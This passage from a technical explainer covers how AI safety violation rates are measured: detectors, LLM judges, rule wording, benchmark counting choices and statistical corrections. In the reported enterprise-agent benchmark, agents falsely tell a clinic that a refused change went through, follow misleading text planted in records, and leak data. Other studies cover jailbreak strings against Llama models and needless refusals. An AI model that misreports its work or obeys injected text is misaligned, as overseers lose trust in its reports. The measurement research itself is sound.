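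OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends much shorter policies than the one that worked well for Bluesky. It reports that the model gives reasonable results with policies of about 10,000 tokens, but early testing suggests that 400 to 600 is best. Bluesky's complete policy would be around 4,000 tokens and Meta's around 35,000. The guide gives no figures from these tests and tells developers to experiment, so the 400 to 600 range is a starting point. It also recommends including four to six short, borderline examples and avoiding words such as "generally" and "usually".

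### Rules or examples?

Wu and colleagues' six examples did worse than a single sentence, but six random examples can hardly represent a whole category. Majumdar and colleagues used ten examples for each label plus ten safe posts. The best method was to choose the most typical posts for each label. The table compares it with the full written policy on the random posts:

| Model | Written policy: precision, recall | Typical examples: precision, recall |
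|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 42%, 67% | 31%, 92% |
| Gemini 3.5 | 55%, 67% | 53%, 67% |
| GPT-5.6 | 31%, 58% | 27%, 88% |

For two of the three models, examples gave much higher recall and lower precision than the written policy. This may be because the written policy also defines what is allowed, so models given examples instead are more likely to flag anything that resembles a violation. But only about 27 of the random posts were unsafe, so even the largest gains in recall mean catching only seven or eight more posts.

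Examples also take more computing power, because many of them contain images. Gemma 4 processed posts about 6.5 times more slowly with examples than with the full written policy. Choosing the examples most similar to each post did worse than choosing typical ones, because the models then flagged too many harmless posts. A model may well flag a harmless post when it appears next to ten similar violations.

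### One prompt or many?

A developer with several policies can put them all in one prompt or run the detector once per policy. OpenAI's guide reports that adding policies to a prompt causes "small but meaningful" losses of accuracy. Separate prompts avoid this, but their false alarms add up. If each of ten prompts independently and wrongly flags 0.5% of acceptable outputs, 4.9% of those outputs receive at least one false flag.

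Zhang and colleagues found that gpt-oss-safeguard-120b did far better on policies with exceptions when it judged the rules one at a time instead of all together. GPT-5.5 also improved on these policies, with the share of cases where it identified exactly the right set of broken rules rising from 35.3% to 51.5%. On simple policies, however, its score fell from 54.0% to 47.8%. GPT-5.5 refused less often when it judged rules separately, and the scores exclude refusals, so the scores for the two methods cover slightly different cases.

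An error on any one of about 16 rules makes the whole set wrong, so the fall does not necessarily mean that GPT-5.5 interpreted the simple rules badly. A model given the whole policy at once can compare the rules and pick those that fit best, which may prevent some of these errors.

Developers can also split the output instead of the rules. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested LLM judges that look for errors in the work of research agents, and found that they were more accurate when they assessed single steps or short parts of an answer than when they assessed everything at once. A rubric improved the detection of errors in final answers for every model tested, by up to 33.7 percentage points, but it sometimes confused weaker judges when they looked for errors in the agents' steps. In the medical study of general and detailed rubrics, by contrast, the weaker grader gained the most from detail.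 Those rubrics contained facts that the small model probably lacked, whereas a list of general quality criteria gives a weak judge more to process without any new information.

Separate checks can catch more violations than an overall verdict but also raise more false alarms. On XSTest, Chatterji and colleagues also tried an LLM judge that gave one verdict on each reply, after which the original model revised the reply. This setup allowed 12 harmful answers and caused 13 needless refusals. Their system that checked 16 statements separately allowed 1 harmful answer but caused 36 needless refusals. The difference is consistent with each check being another chance to flag a reply, although the two systems also differed in how they combined evidence and corrected replies.

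### What happens to violations outside the list?

Detailed rules make known errors easier to measure and correct. In *Autorubric* (2026), which presents a tool for grading with separate criteria, judges had a recall of 70% for brevity but only 14% for verbosity. A single overall score would have hidden this difference, and a developer wouldn't have known which check to fix.

The drawback is that a judge may treat the list as complete. The rubric of the ordering chatbot's judge, for example, had no category for cart mistakes, and a detailed list may make such gaps harder to notice. A detector may also hardly use many of the listed rules. In one of Majumdar and colleagues' tests, two models cited rules to justify their verdicts, and about 40% of the policy's 177 rules were never cited by either.

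Few experiments test recall on violations that the specification leaves out. One in *LPG* comes close. It took conversations that broke a rule in the supplied policy and deleted only that rule, so the correct verdict became "safe". The general model Qwen3-4B gave that verdict in 64% of cases, or 82% with step-by-step reasoning, and DynaGuard-8B gave it in 36%.

*LPG* counts the remaining flags as errors because the conversations no longer broke any rule on the list. But the conversations were as harmful as before, so these flags are useful to a developer who worries that the list is incomplete. DynaGuard still flagged about 64% of the conversations. For that developer, the model that followed the policy most faithfully was the worst at catching harm the policy left out.

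But the experiment doesn't show that DynaGuard detected the harm without help from the rules. With no rules, all three models labelled nearly everything safe, and their F1 fell below 6%. Some of the flags may have come from a neighbouring rule that partly fitted. DynaGuard's verdicts also depended on the order of the rules. When *LPG* rearranged them, DynaGuard's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2% on average.

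The simplest remedy is a catch-all category. Majumdar and colleagues' prompts include one called "other-unsafe", for content that violates the policy but fits none of the specific labels. Because such a category is necessarily vague, it will cause more false alarms than a specific rule, so its flags should go to a person instead of blocking the output. OpenAI's guide similarly advises developers to provide a way to send ambiguous cases to manual review.

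Suppose a catch-all judge is added to the strict detector from the earlier example, which caught 645 of 1,000 violations. If it performs like the judge without a checklist, it will catch 76% of the other 355 violations and wrongly flag 8.9% of the 99,000 acceptable outputs. That adds about 270 true flags and 8,800 false ones, a precision of 3%. This is too low for blocking, but a person who reads 200 of these flags chosen at random will find about six violations, about five of them of unlisted kinds. The estimate assumes that the judge catches unlisted violations as often as listed ones, which may be optimistic.

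Many test sets would penalise a detector for using a catch-all category correctly. Majumdar and colleagues' annotators marked a post as unsafe only if it met the definition of a specific category. A post that was harmful in some other way counted as safe, so a model that labelled it "other-unsafe" would have been marked wrong. A fairer test withholds some rules from the detector but still counts violations of them. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) uses this design for models that predict whether an AI agent will act unsafely. It gives the same model a complete policy, rules derived from a sample of training cases, or only general safety advice, and scores every version against the complete set of rules.

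## How do the rules and their wording change the measured violation rate?

A reported violation rate can change while the model stays the same. The specification may classify different outputs as violations, the detector may make different errors, or the evaluators may include different outputs in the count.

Suppose a company's chatbot writes 10,000 replies, of which 200 are violations. The detector catches 80% of the violations and flags 0.5% of the acceptable replies, and the company reports the share of replies flagged. Any one of three changes could then produce the same rise:

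| | Violations | Replies counted | Flags | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 200 | 10,000 | 209 | 2.1% |
| A new rule turns 100 acceptable replies into violations | 300 | 10,000 | 289 | 2.9% |
| A new detector catches 90% and wrongly flags 1.1% | 200 | 10,000 | 288 | 2.9% |
| The company stops counting 3,400 harmless greetings | 200 | 6,600 | 192 | 2.9% |

Someone who sees only the two rates can't tell which change took place, or whether the chatbot itself got worse.

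### Exceptions and duties

An output is a violation if it breaks at least one rule and no exception excuses it. For a fixed set of outputs, adding an exception therefore cannot raise the true violation rate, and adding a rule cannot lower it. The reported rate usually moves the same way, unless the detector misapplies the new text.

Duties tend to raise the rate more than prohibitions, because a model can break a duty by leaving something out. If an airline chatbot has a duty to mention the refund deadline, every reply about refunds that omits it is a violation, even if everything in the reply is true, whereas a ban on stating false fares affects only replies that state one. If 5% of the chatbot's replies concern refunds and 40% of those omit the deadline, the new duty adds at most two percentage points, which would double a rate of 2%. Changing a single word can have this effect, since no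 reply can break the rule "The assistant may mention the deadline", but replacing "may" with "must" turns it into a duty.

### Different rates from the same outputs

In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) used eight detectors that are common in research to judge the same 1,040 replies. The replies came from two older Meta models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, which were each given 520 harmful requests with added strings of characters meant to defeat their safeguards. The measured violation rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the detector. One of the researchers also labelled every reply and counted 4.2% of Llama 2's and 5.0% of Llama 3's as violations.

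All eight detectors agreed on 928 of the replies. The other 112 contained 39 of the 48 violations the researcher had labelled, so disagreement over about a tenth of the replies changed the rate fourfold.

The choice of detector also changed which model looked safer. The HarmBench benchmark's classifier put the violation rate at 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, though chance could explain that gap. OpenAI's moderation model put the rates at 3.5% and 7.7%. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of Llama 3's 26 labelled violations, mostly fake news and other misinformation. The moderation model flagged 34 Llama 3 replies that the researcher considered acceptable, 32 of which were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or weapons.

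Flagging a refusal to explain bomb-making is an error under any sensible definition of a violation, but other disagreements arise because detectors define violations differently. The moderation model has no category for misinformation, so it missed many replies that it was not designed to catch. When Llama 3 answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear, two detectors flagged the story for violence and two others passed it as parody.

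The threshold also matters, as it did for Qwen3Guard's middle category. One LLM judge scored replies from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more as violations gave a rate of 4.6%, and counting only 5s gave 1.3%. The threshold mattered much less for a judge that scored from 0 to 10, because nearly all its scores were close to one end or the other.

A detector that made the same errors on every model would usually still rank the models correctly, even though its measured rates would be wrong. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the errors differ. Two systems both have a true violation rate of 50%, and the detector is right 80% of the time on each. But it has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 30% on one system, and 76% and 16% on the other, so the measured violation rates are 60% and 46%. The paper also cites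 an earlier study in which judges often mistook a safe habit of Claude 2.1 for harmful behaviour, a mistake they rarely made with other models. Evaluators who compare models should therefore measure the detector's recall and false-positive rate separately for each model, since overall accuracy can hide the difference.

### Rules that judges read differently

Researchers can't always separate a detector's errors from the definition of a violation, because a written rule can have more than one reasonable reading. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, gave three LLM judges the complete OpenAI Model Spec and 5,000 replies from OpenAI's models. Each judge labelled each reply compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous, and the researchers counted the last two labels as flags. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the replies,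 Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%.

These rates are high partly because the requests were designed to make two values conflict. In one request, a user asks for a board-meeting paragraph that presents a 50% saving on IT costs as certain and omits every caveat. The rates are weak evidence about ordinary traffic, but such requests are useful for finding unclear rules.

The researchers summarise the judges' agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

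κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement, averaged over all pairs of judges, and P_e is the agreement expected if they had flagged replies at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The three pairs agreed on 67.5%, 72.4% and 76.8% of the replies, so P_o is 72%. The judges flagged 40% of the replies on average, so P_e is 0.4² + 0.6², or 52%. Kappa is therefore (0.72 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.42, which people usually call moderate agreement.

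Two models can flag similar shares of replies but disagree about which ones to flag. Gemini's and o3's flag rates differed by only one percentage point, but the two models gave different verdicts on 23% of the replies. This means Gemini passed about 31% of the replies that o3 flagged. o3 also flagged about 19% of the replies that Claude passed, so Claude was not simply stricter than o3.

How the researchers combined the judges' verdicts changed the measured violation rate even more. In the scenarios where OpenAI's models had behaved most differently from each other, the measured rate at which all five models broke the Model Spec was 9.7% if a majority of judges had to flag a reply, and 49.4% if one judge was enough.

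Zhang and colleagues attributed most of the disagreements to different interpretations of the rules rather than oversights. In one case, a user asked how a bank's algorithm assesses the risk of a loan, and the model answered with a simplified example. Claude accepted the answer as educational, but the o3 judge flagged it because it did not say that the model wasn't a licensed financial professional. In another case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change. The o3 judge passed the curriculum because it contained nothing false, while Claude flagged it as inaccurate because it left out well-established science. Both disputes are about whether the Model Spec requires the model to add something, a disclaimer in the first case and a mention of the missing topics in the second.

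These examples are convincing, but the researchers don't say how many disputes they examined or how many were interpretive. A judge that has overlooked a sentence in a long document can also write a plausible defence of its verdict. A direct test would be to clarify the disputed rules and rerun the judges. Disagreements caused by vague wording should then mostly disappear.

### Rules that conflict

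Sometimes no reading of the rules lets a model comply. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, searched the text of OpenAI's Model Spec for such conflicts with a system called VeriSpec. It works in three steps:

1. It splits the document into rules, each with the situation in which it applies, the behaviour it requires and its level of authority. The version of August 18, 2026 yielded 405 rules.
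2. It groups related rules that have the same authority, because the Model Spec already says that a rule with higher authority wins. This gave 32 groups.
3. A language model searches each group five times. To report a conflict, it must describe a concrete situation in which both rules apply, explain why no reply can satisfy both, and show that no exception or example elsewhere in the document settles the matter.

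VeriSpec reported 13 possible conflicts, and two reviewers confirmed five of them. When the third step did not require evidence, the same model reported 221, of which only three were confirmed on review.

One confirmed conflict between rules concerns translation. Suppose a developer's program requests a translation of the sentence "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" and will process the result automatically. One rule requires the model to return such output without comment, and another requires it to point out false premises. A judge will pass a plain translation under the first rule but flag it under the second, so the measured violation rate depends on which rule the judge applies. No improvement in the model can bring the rate to zero under both rules.

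Another of the five is more doubtful. One rule allows the model to be polite to avoid worsening a person's worries about their appearance, and the other forbids flattery. A model that avoids flattery breaks neither rule, because it doesn't have to use the permission.

The effect of five conflicts among 405 rules on a violation rate depends on how often situations where the rules conflict arise, which Xie and colleagues did not measure. VeriSpec may also have missed conflicts, and it didn't check for rules that are merely vague, which seem to have caused most of the disputes in the study of three judges.

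### Which outputs count

The violation rate also depends on which outputs it is measured on. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports results for several sets of outputs, including one of deliberately hard conversations and one broadly representative of recent traffic. On the representative set, OpenAI estimates that 99.9534% of the model's replies comply with its harassment policy, which means about 47 violations per 100,000 replies before any other safeguard acts.

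The violation rate also depends on which replies evaluators judge and whether they count by reply or by conversation. In its standard tests, OpenAI judges only the last reply in a conversation, but in its newer tests of long conversations about mental health, it judges every reply. Suppose a conversation contains 20 replies and only the seventh is a violation. The violation rate is 0% if evaluators judge only the final reply, 5% if they judge every reply, and 100% if they count conversations with at least one violation.

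Hard test sets can also be unfair to older models. OpenAI built its hard set around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well. If two models each failed in 1% of cases, but in different ones, a test made up only of the older model's failures would show the older model failing every time and the newer one hardly ever, although neither is better overall. OpenAI's set is less extreme because it draws on several models and includes cases they sometimes handled correctly, but it is still biased against the older models.

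### Forty percent of runs on Era by Eon

*An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, October 2026) shows how several of these choices affect a single result. It tested 19 models as agents in simulated companies, using Era by Eon, a product that generates a company's data and imitates its software, including customer records, support tickets and chat. The agents received 41 ordinary requests, each containing something that could lead to misconduct. In one, the agent had to correct a patient's allergy record and tell the clinic that it had done so. The system refused the change, but in 10 of 57 runs the agent told the clinic that the record was up to date.

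The models made three attempts per task, for a total of 2,337 runs, of which 2,304 ended in an answer. The researchers found violations in 918 (40%) of the answered runs. The most common violation was making false claims (290 runs), followed by accepting or following misleading text that the researchers had planted in the records (266) and sending sensitive data to the wrong people (249).

The researchers counted attempts as violations, not only completed actions. The benchmark blocks every change, so an agent that tries to send a customer a confidential risk score always fails. The run still counts as a violation, though it would not under a rule that required actual disclosure.

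Code checked every run for patterns of misconduct that the researchers had defined for that task, and a person then read each flagged run and decided whether it contained a violation. This review removes false alarms, but nobody read the unflagged runs for violations. The 40% rate therefore includes only runs with violations that the patterns caught and a person confirmed. A run with harmful behavior outside those patterns is counted as having no violation. If 5% of the 1,386 runs without a confirmed violation contained such behavior, the true rate would be about 43%. Researchers could estimate how many violations the patterns missed by reading a random sample of the unflagged runs.

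Sadon and colleagues wrote additional rules, which they call rulings, for cases that did not fit the patterns, and applied them to every model. Some rulings make exceptions. For example, sending patient data back to the clinic that owns it is not a disclosure. Other rulings add violations. For example, an agent may decline to share a confidential score, but saying that no such score exists is a false claim.

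The researchers set some of the rulings after they had seen a first version of the results. These turned 33 runs of nine models into violations. If they cleared no other runs, they raised the overall rate only from 38.4% to 39.8%, but the rate of Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 17% to 22%. The same model also refused to start one task in all three attempts, and the benchmark leaves unanswered runs out of the count. Its rate therefore depends on two separate choices:

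| How the runs of Claude Opus 5.5 are counted | Violations | Runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the late rulings | about 20 | 120 | 17% |
| After the late rulings (the published result) | 26 | 120 | 22% |
| Refusals to start counted as violations | 29 | 123 | 24% |
| Refusals to start counted as acceptable | 26 | 123 | 21% |

Sadon and colleagues give the 24% figure because leaving out unanswered runs favours models that refuse hard tasks. But in this task, a user wants the agent to delete records that company policy says it must keep, so the agent should refuse. The 21% figure is therefore at least as defensible.

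Three other models had published rates between 22% and 24%, and the researchers treat them as tied with Claude Opus 5.5. If the late rulings did not affect those three, it was about five points ahead of them before the rulings and level with them afterwards.

### What makes rates comparable

Two violation rates are comparable only if evaluators measured the same thing with similar accuracy both times. Evaluators therefore need to publish a fixed version of the rules and report its version number or date with every rate. They also need to report the detector's version, because an update to an LLM judge can change its verdicts even if its instructions stay the same.

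When the rules change, evaluators can regrade the old outputs under the new rules. Suppose a model had a violation rate of 4% in March under the old rules, and its successor had 5% in June under the new ones. If the March outputs have a rate of 7% under the new rules, the rule change added three points and the newer model is two points better, provided that both models received similar requests. Evaluators have to regrade all the old outputs, including those the detector passed, because a new duty mostly creates violations among replies that broke no earlier rule.

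This requires detailed records. Sadon and colleagues store the full record of each run, along with the prompts, settings, code version and a fingerprint of the company's data. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the records of earlier studies were not detailed enough.

Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, graded six OpenAI models under one version of the Model Spec. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases and GPT-5 Thinking in 89%, so their violation rates were 28% and 11%. Guo and Wolfe expected part of this improvement because the Model Spec had changed since the older models were trained. GPT-4o lost points for breaking some rules that it may never have been trained on. The comparison therefore measures how closely each model matches the behaviour OpenAI wants now. Xie and colleagues point out that outsiders don't know which version OpenAI used to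 train a given model, so outsiders can't check whether each model followed the rules of its own time.

Using the same rules and the same judge for all six models does not remove every source of bias. The judge was GPT-5 Thinking, which also received the highest score. Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that some language models favour their own outputs, and Guo and Wolfe do not report the judge's error rates separately for each model. Their threshold is also strict, since the judge scores each reply from 1 to 7 and only a 6 or 7 counts as compliant.

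Overall rates depend on how many test cases each category has, so evaluators should also publish results by category. On Era by Eon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both had a rate of 22%, but they failed at different work:

| | Refunds and order support | Confidential fields and planted documents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 of 18 runs | 12 of 36 runs |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12 of 18 runs | 3 of 36 runs |

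If a company's work were split equally between these two categories, the predicted rates would be 17% for GPT-6 Astra and 38% for Claude Opus 5.5. If 80% of the work involved confidential fields and planted documents, the rates would be 27% and 20%, and the order would reverse. Readers can use the results by category to calculate a rate for a different mix of work, but such predictions are rough because the number of runs is small.

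A violation rate should be reported with the number of outputs left out of the denominator and the reasons for leaving them out. Reporting how much useful work the model did also helps. Nova Pro, an Amazon model, had a violation rate of 23% on Era by Eon, but it completed only 30 of its 122 answered runs correctly, the fewest of any model. In most of the other answered runs, it broke no rule but failed to do the task.

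### Changing the rules after seeing the results

Rules that evaluators write after seeing the results may well be better than the original ones, since grading often changes people's criteria, though this can look like changing the standard unfairly. One of the late rulings on Era by Eon covers an agent that sends a change and a message reporting it at the same moment. Under the ruling, the message is not a false claim, because the agent can't yet know that the system will refuse the change. That seems fair, and evaluators would find it hard to think of before reading such a run. Keeping a rule that everyone now considers wrong would make the rates comparable over time, but they would measure the wrong thing.

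A late rule can favour some models, even if nobody intends it. People who have seen the results may know which models a new rule will hurt, and they may look harder for excuses when a model they expected to do well has failed. Nothing suggests that this happened on Era by Eon, where the late rulings raised the rate of one of the best models. But the paper gives before-and-after rates only for Claude Opus 5.5, so readers can't see how the rulings affected the other eight models.

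Choosing which failures to study can also introduce bias. Seven of the 41 tasks in Era by Eon recreate failures that the researchers had found in earlier runs. Models from those runs may be at a disadvantage because some tasks were chosen partly because they had failed them, while a model with different weaknesses would not be.

Evaluators can reduce these risks by revising the rules on one set of outputs and measuring on another. Wan and colleagues wrote their labelling guideline after a pilot round and finalized it before they labelled the replies. Hiding the models' names from whoever writes the rules also helps. If a gap in the rules turns up later, evaluators can add a ruling, apply it to every model and publish each model's rate with and without it.

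## How can the true violation rate be estimated from a detector that errs?

In the example of a chatbot with 200 violations among 10,000 replies, a new detector raised the reported rate from 2.1% to 2.9%, although the true rate stayed at 2%. Evaluators who know each detector's recall and false-positive rate can calculate the true rate from the reported one. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the usual method in 1978, for medical screening tests.

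As in the formula for precision, the flag rate g is the sum of the right and the wrong flags. With prevalence π, recall r and false-positive rate f:

g = rπ + f(1 − π)

Subtracting f from both sides gives g − f = (r − f)π, so

π = (g − f) / (r − f)

The old detector flagged 2.09% of the replies, with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%. To estimate the true violation rate, subtract the false-positive rate from both the flagged share and the recall, then divide the first result by the second, which gives 1.59/79.5, or 2%. The new detector flagged 2.88%, with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1.1%, and the same calculation gives 1.78/88.9, which is also 2%.

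### A judge of agents with memory

Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, studied office assistants that remember earlier tasks. Such an assistant might copy one patient's treatment details into a reply to another patient. An LLM judge looked for violations of this and other kinds, and a person checked its verdicts. The table covers 855 replies that the assistants wrote with their memory switched off:

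| | Judge flags it | Judge passes it |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | 79 | 4 |
| Acceptable reply | 35 | 737 |

The judge flagged 114 of 855 replies, or 13.3%, but only 83 of the 855 (9.7%) were violations. It caught 79 of the 83 violations, a recall of 95.2%, and wrongly flagged 35 of the other 772 replies, a false-positive rate of 4.5%. The corrected estimate is (13.3 − 4.5)/(95.2 − 4.5), or 9.7%.

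The match is exact because the flag rate and the error rates both come from the same 855 replies, so it confirms only the algebra. In practice, evaluators apply the correction to unlabelled outputs and must assume that the detector has the same error rates on them.

### Low recall and unstable estimates

Zhang and colleagues, who studied the food-ordering chatbot, show how much the estimated violation rate can depend on an unmeasured false-positive rate. Suppose a detector flags 10% of outputs and has a recall of 20%. The true rate is 10/20, or 50%, if the detector raises no false flags, but (10 − 5)/(20 − 5), or 33%, if its false-positive rate is 5%. They offer these figures only as an illustration, because they had not measured the false-positive rate and their recall figure is for recurring patterns of error rather than single replies.

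A flag rate of zero is even less informative. The formula then gives an estimate of zero if f is zero and a negative estimate otherwise. But the chatbot's quality gate flagged none of 100 conversations in which people confirmed 23 defects. Even a detector with a recall of 20% and no false flags has about a 5% chance of flagging none of 100 outputs when 15% of them are violations. With a recall of 2%, it would flag none of the 100 about 13% of the time even if all of them were violations.

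The correction also becomes unstable when recall is only slightly above the false-positive rate, because it divides any error in g by r − f. If r is 80% and f is 0.5%, an error of one percentage point in the flag rate changes the estimate by 1.3 points. If r is 15% and f is 10%, the same error changes it by 20 points. When r equals f, the detector flags violations and acceptable outputs equally often, so the flag rate does not depend on prevalence and cannot be used to estimate it. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) therefore lists r > f as an assumption of the method.

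*AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) measured how often language models endorse authoritarian statements. It counted an answer only if three judges all flagged it, which kept the false-positive rate at 3% but limited recall to 38%. After correction for these errors, the estimated rate for GigaChat, a Russian model, was 79%, with a 95% interval from 52% to 100%. That estimate implies that all three judges flagged about 31% of its answers. If their true recall on GigaChat's answers were 31% instead of 38%, the same share of flagged answers would give a corrected rate of 99%. The intervals for EuroLLM and Grok 4.1 Fast also reached 100%.

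### Rare violations

When violations are rare, the false-positive rate matters more than recall. Pinterest's daily estimate of how often users view posts that break its policies has to deal with this problem. It concerns platform content, but the same arithmetic applies to the outputs of generative models. Dobi and colleagues describe three steps:

1. The system draws a random sample in which a post's chance of selection is proportional to its views times (s + ε). Here s is a risk score from an existing safety model, and the small constant ε gives even posts with very low scores a chance.
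2. A language model labels each sampled post under the written policy.
3. The system reweights the labels, because the sample contains too many risky posts.

Since both the chance of selection and the quantity of interest are proportional to views, the views cancel out. If y is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

π = Σ [y / (s + ε)] / Σ [1 / (s + ε)], summed over the sampled posts

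In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 posts, with ε small enough to ignore, 200 posts have a score of 0.5 and 40 of them are violations. The other 800 have a score of 0.01 and two are violations. Violations make up 4.2% of the sample, but weighting each post by the inverse of its score gives an estimate of (80 + 200)/(400 + 80,000), or 0.35% of views. The two low-scoring violations account for more than 70% of that estimate. As in stratified sampling, a poor risk score makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, a much worse score widened the 95% range by 63% and left the average estimate almost unchanged. On Pinterest, violations were 6 to 11 times more common in the sample when the score was used than when posts were sampled by views alone.

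Reweighting corrects for how the system chose the posts, but not for the language model's labelling mistakes. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a model with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate correctly flags 0.09% of views and wrongly flags another 0.1%, so the measured rate is 0.19%, nearly double the true rate. Dobi and colleagues therefore write their prompts mainly to avoid false positives. They normally publish the uncorrected rate, and apply the Rogan–Gladen correction when the false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured prevalence or when labelling errors could be mistaken for a real trend.

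Measuring such a small false-positive rate takes a lot of work. To know a rate of 0.1% to within a fifth of its value, people would have to label about 96,000 acceptable posts. It is easier to read a sample of the flags. The share of outputs that a detector flags rightly is rπ, which also equals the flag rate times precision, so

π = g × precision / r

If people read 400 flags chosen at random and confirm 190, precision is 47.5%, give or take 5 points. Multiplying the flag rate of 0.19% by this precision and dividing by the recall of 0.9 gives an estimated violation rate of about 0.1%. This method replaces the false-positive rate with precision, which takes only a few hundred labels to measure, but evaluators still need to know recall.

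### Correcting with a random sample of human labels

Another method, prediction-powered inference, requires neither recall nor the false-positive rate. People label a random sample of m outputs, and evaluators compare the number of flags in that sample with the number of violations:

π = g − (flags in the sample − violations in the sample) / m

In the example from the start, 1,000 of 100,000 outputs are violations and the detector flags 1,295. A random sample of 2,000 outputs would contain about 26 flags and 20 violations. The difference of 6 equals the false flags minus the misses, because correct flags are included in both counts. Subtracting 6/2,000 from the overall flag rate of 1.3% gives an estimated violation rate of 1.0%. Because the sample comes from the outputs in question, evaluators don't have to assume anything about how the detector behaves elsewhere.

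Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare this method with the Rogan–Gladen correction and with a tuned version:

π = (violations in the sample) / m + λ × (g − flag rate in the sample)

Setting λ to 0 ignores the detector, and setting it to 1 gives the basic method. When most outputs are unlabelled, the best value is close to the detector's precision minus the share of violations among unflagged outputs. That difference is about 0.6 here, so if the whole collection has one more flag than expected from the sample, it probably has only about 0.6 more violations.

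Their variance formulas give these standard errors for the example, with 2,000 random labels and a true rate of 1%:

| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Count the violations in the sample and ignore the detector | 0.22 points |
| Rogan–Gladen, with r and f measured on the sample | 0.23 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.19 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 0.16 points |

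Here the Rogan–Gladen correction gives a slightly worse estimate than ignoring the detector. The tuned method improves the estimate's precision about as much as nearly doubling the number of labels would.

Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples, the Rogan–Gladen estimate varies more than the basic prediction-powered estimate unless the detector is perfect. The gap is largest for weak detectors. In simulations with a recall of 60% and a false-positive rate of 40%, Rogan–Gladen ranges were about ten times as wide as those of the tuned method.

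They also tested the methods on real votes in which people chose between answers from Claude Opus 4 and one of three other models. Two LLM judges predicted the votes, and the methods could use a tenth of the true votes, between 41 and 49 for each pair of models. The Rogan–Gladen ranges for Claude's win rate were 76 to 96 points wide, which makes them almost uninformative, since a win rate can only lie between 0% and 100%. The tuned ranges were 27 to 30 points wide. But applying the standard formula to the labelled votes alone gives ranges about 24 to 26 points wide, so judges this weak added little or nothing to the human labels.

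The Rogan–Gladen correction is attractive mainly because evaluators can reuse error rates they measured earlier or on another model, whereas prediction-powered inference needs new labels for each collection of outputs.

### Do error rates carry over?

The study of office assistants shows how badly reuse can fail. The same judge assessed 855 replies to the same requests with the assistants' memory switched on. It flagged 175 of the 177 violations, but also 112 of the 678 acceptable replies. Recall barely changed, but the false-positive rate rose from 4.5% to 16.5% overall, and from about 1% to about 29% in a simulated university registrar's office. In one case there, the judge classified giving a student his own records as a leak.

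| | Memory off | Memory on | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 9.7% | 20.7% | 11 points |
| Uncorrected flags | 13.3% | 33.6% | 20 points |
| Corrected with the error rates for memory off | 9.7% | 32.0% | 22 points |

Reusing the error rates makes the effect of memory look twice as large as it is, and the corrected comparison is slightly worse than the uncorrected one. Correcting the set with memory off using the error rates from the set with memory on gives an impossible violation rate of −4%.

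Al-Tawaha and colleagues also report that violations become more common as memory accumulates. They argue that the judge's false alarms can't explain this trend, because none of the causes they identified for these errors depends on how much the assistant remembers. They may be right, but the false-positive rate nearly quadrupled with memory on, so separate error rates for short and long memories would strengthen the argument.

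In November 2026, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, gave an exact formula for the bias that remains in large samples. If evaluators measured r and f on one set of outputs, and the rates on the new set are r′ and f′, the estimate is off by

[π(r′ − r) + (1 − π)(f′ − f)] / (r − f)

For the assistants with memory, the gap between 32.0% and 20.7% is (0.207 × 0.037 + 0.793 × 0.120)/0.907, or 11.3 points. Almost all of it comes from the false-positive rate. When violations are rare, even a small change in that rate can greatly distort the estimate.

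A judge's error rates can differ between agents even when the agents' identities are hidden from it. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis in which three judges recognised 84% to 88% of successful runs among the shortest third, but only 18% to 48% among the longest. Such judges would therefore miss a larger share of the successful runs of an agent that takes more steps.

One test with four agents corrected each agent's success rate using the judge's average error rates, which were known exactly. The corrected rates were off by up to 24.5 points, and the method never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 runs. When people labelled a random sample of each agent's runs, the largest bias was below 0.3 points. The data were partly simulated, so the size of these errors may not be typical.

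*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) reports a similar problem with real coding agents. It compared 20 pairs of older and newer agents, using software tests to determine which of their code changes worked. Correcting the newer agent's results with the judges' error rates on the older agent raised the error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points. The judges also accepted failed code more often when it came from more capable agents, perhaps because those agents' mistakes look more convincing. If the same holds for violations, a detector may miss more of them as models improve.

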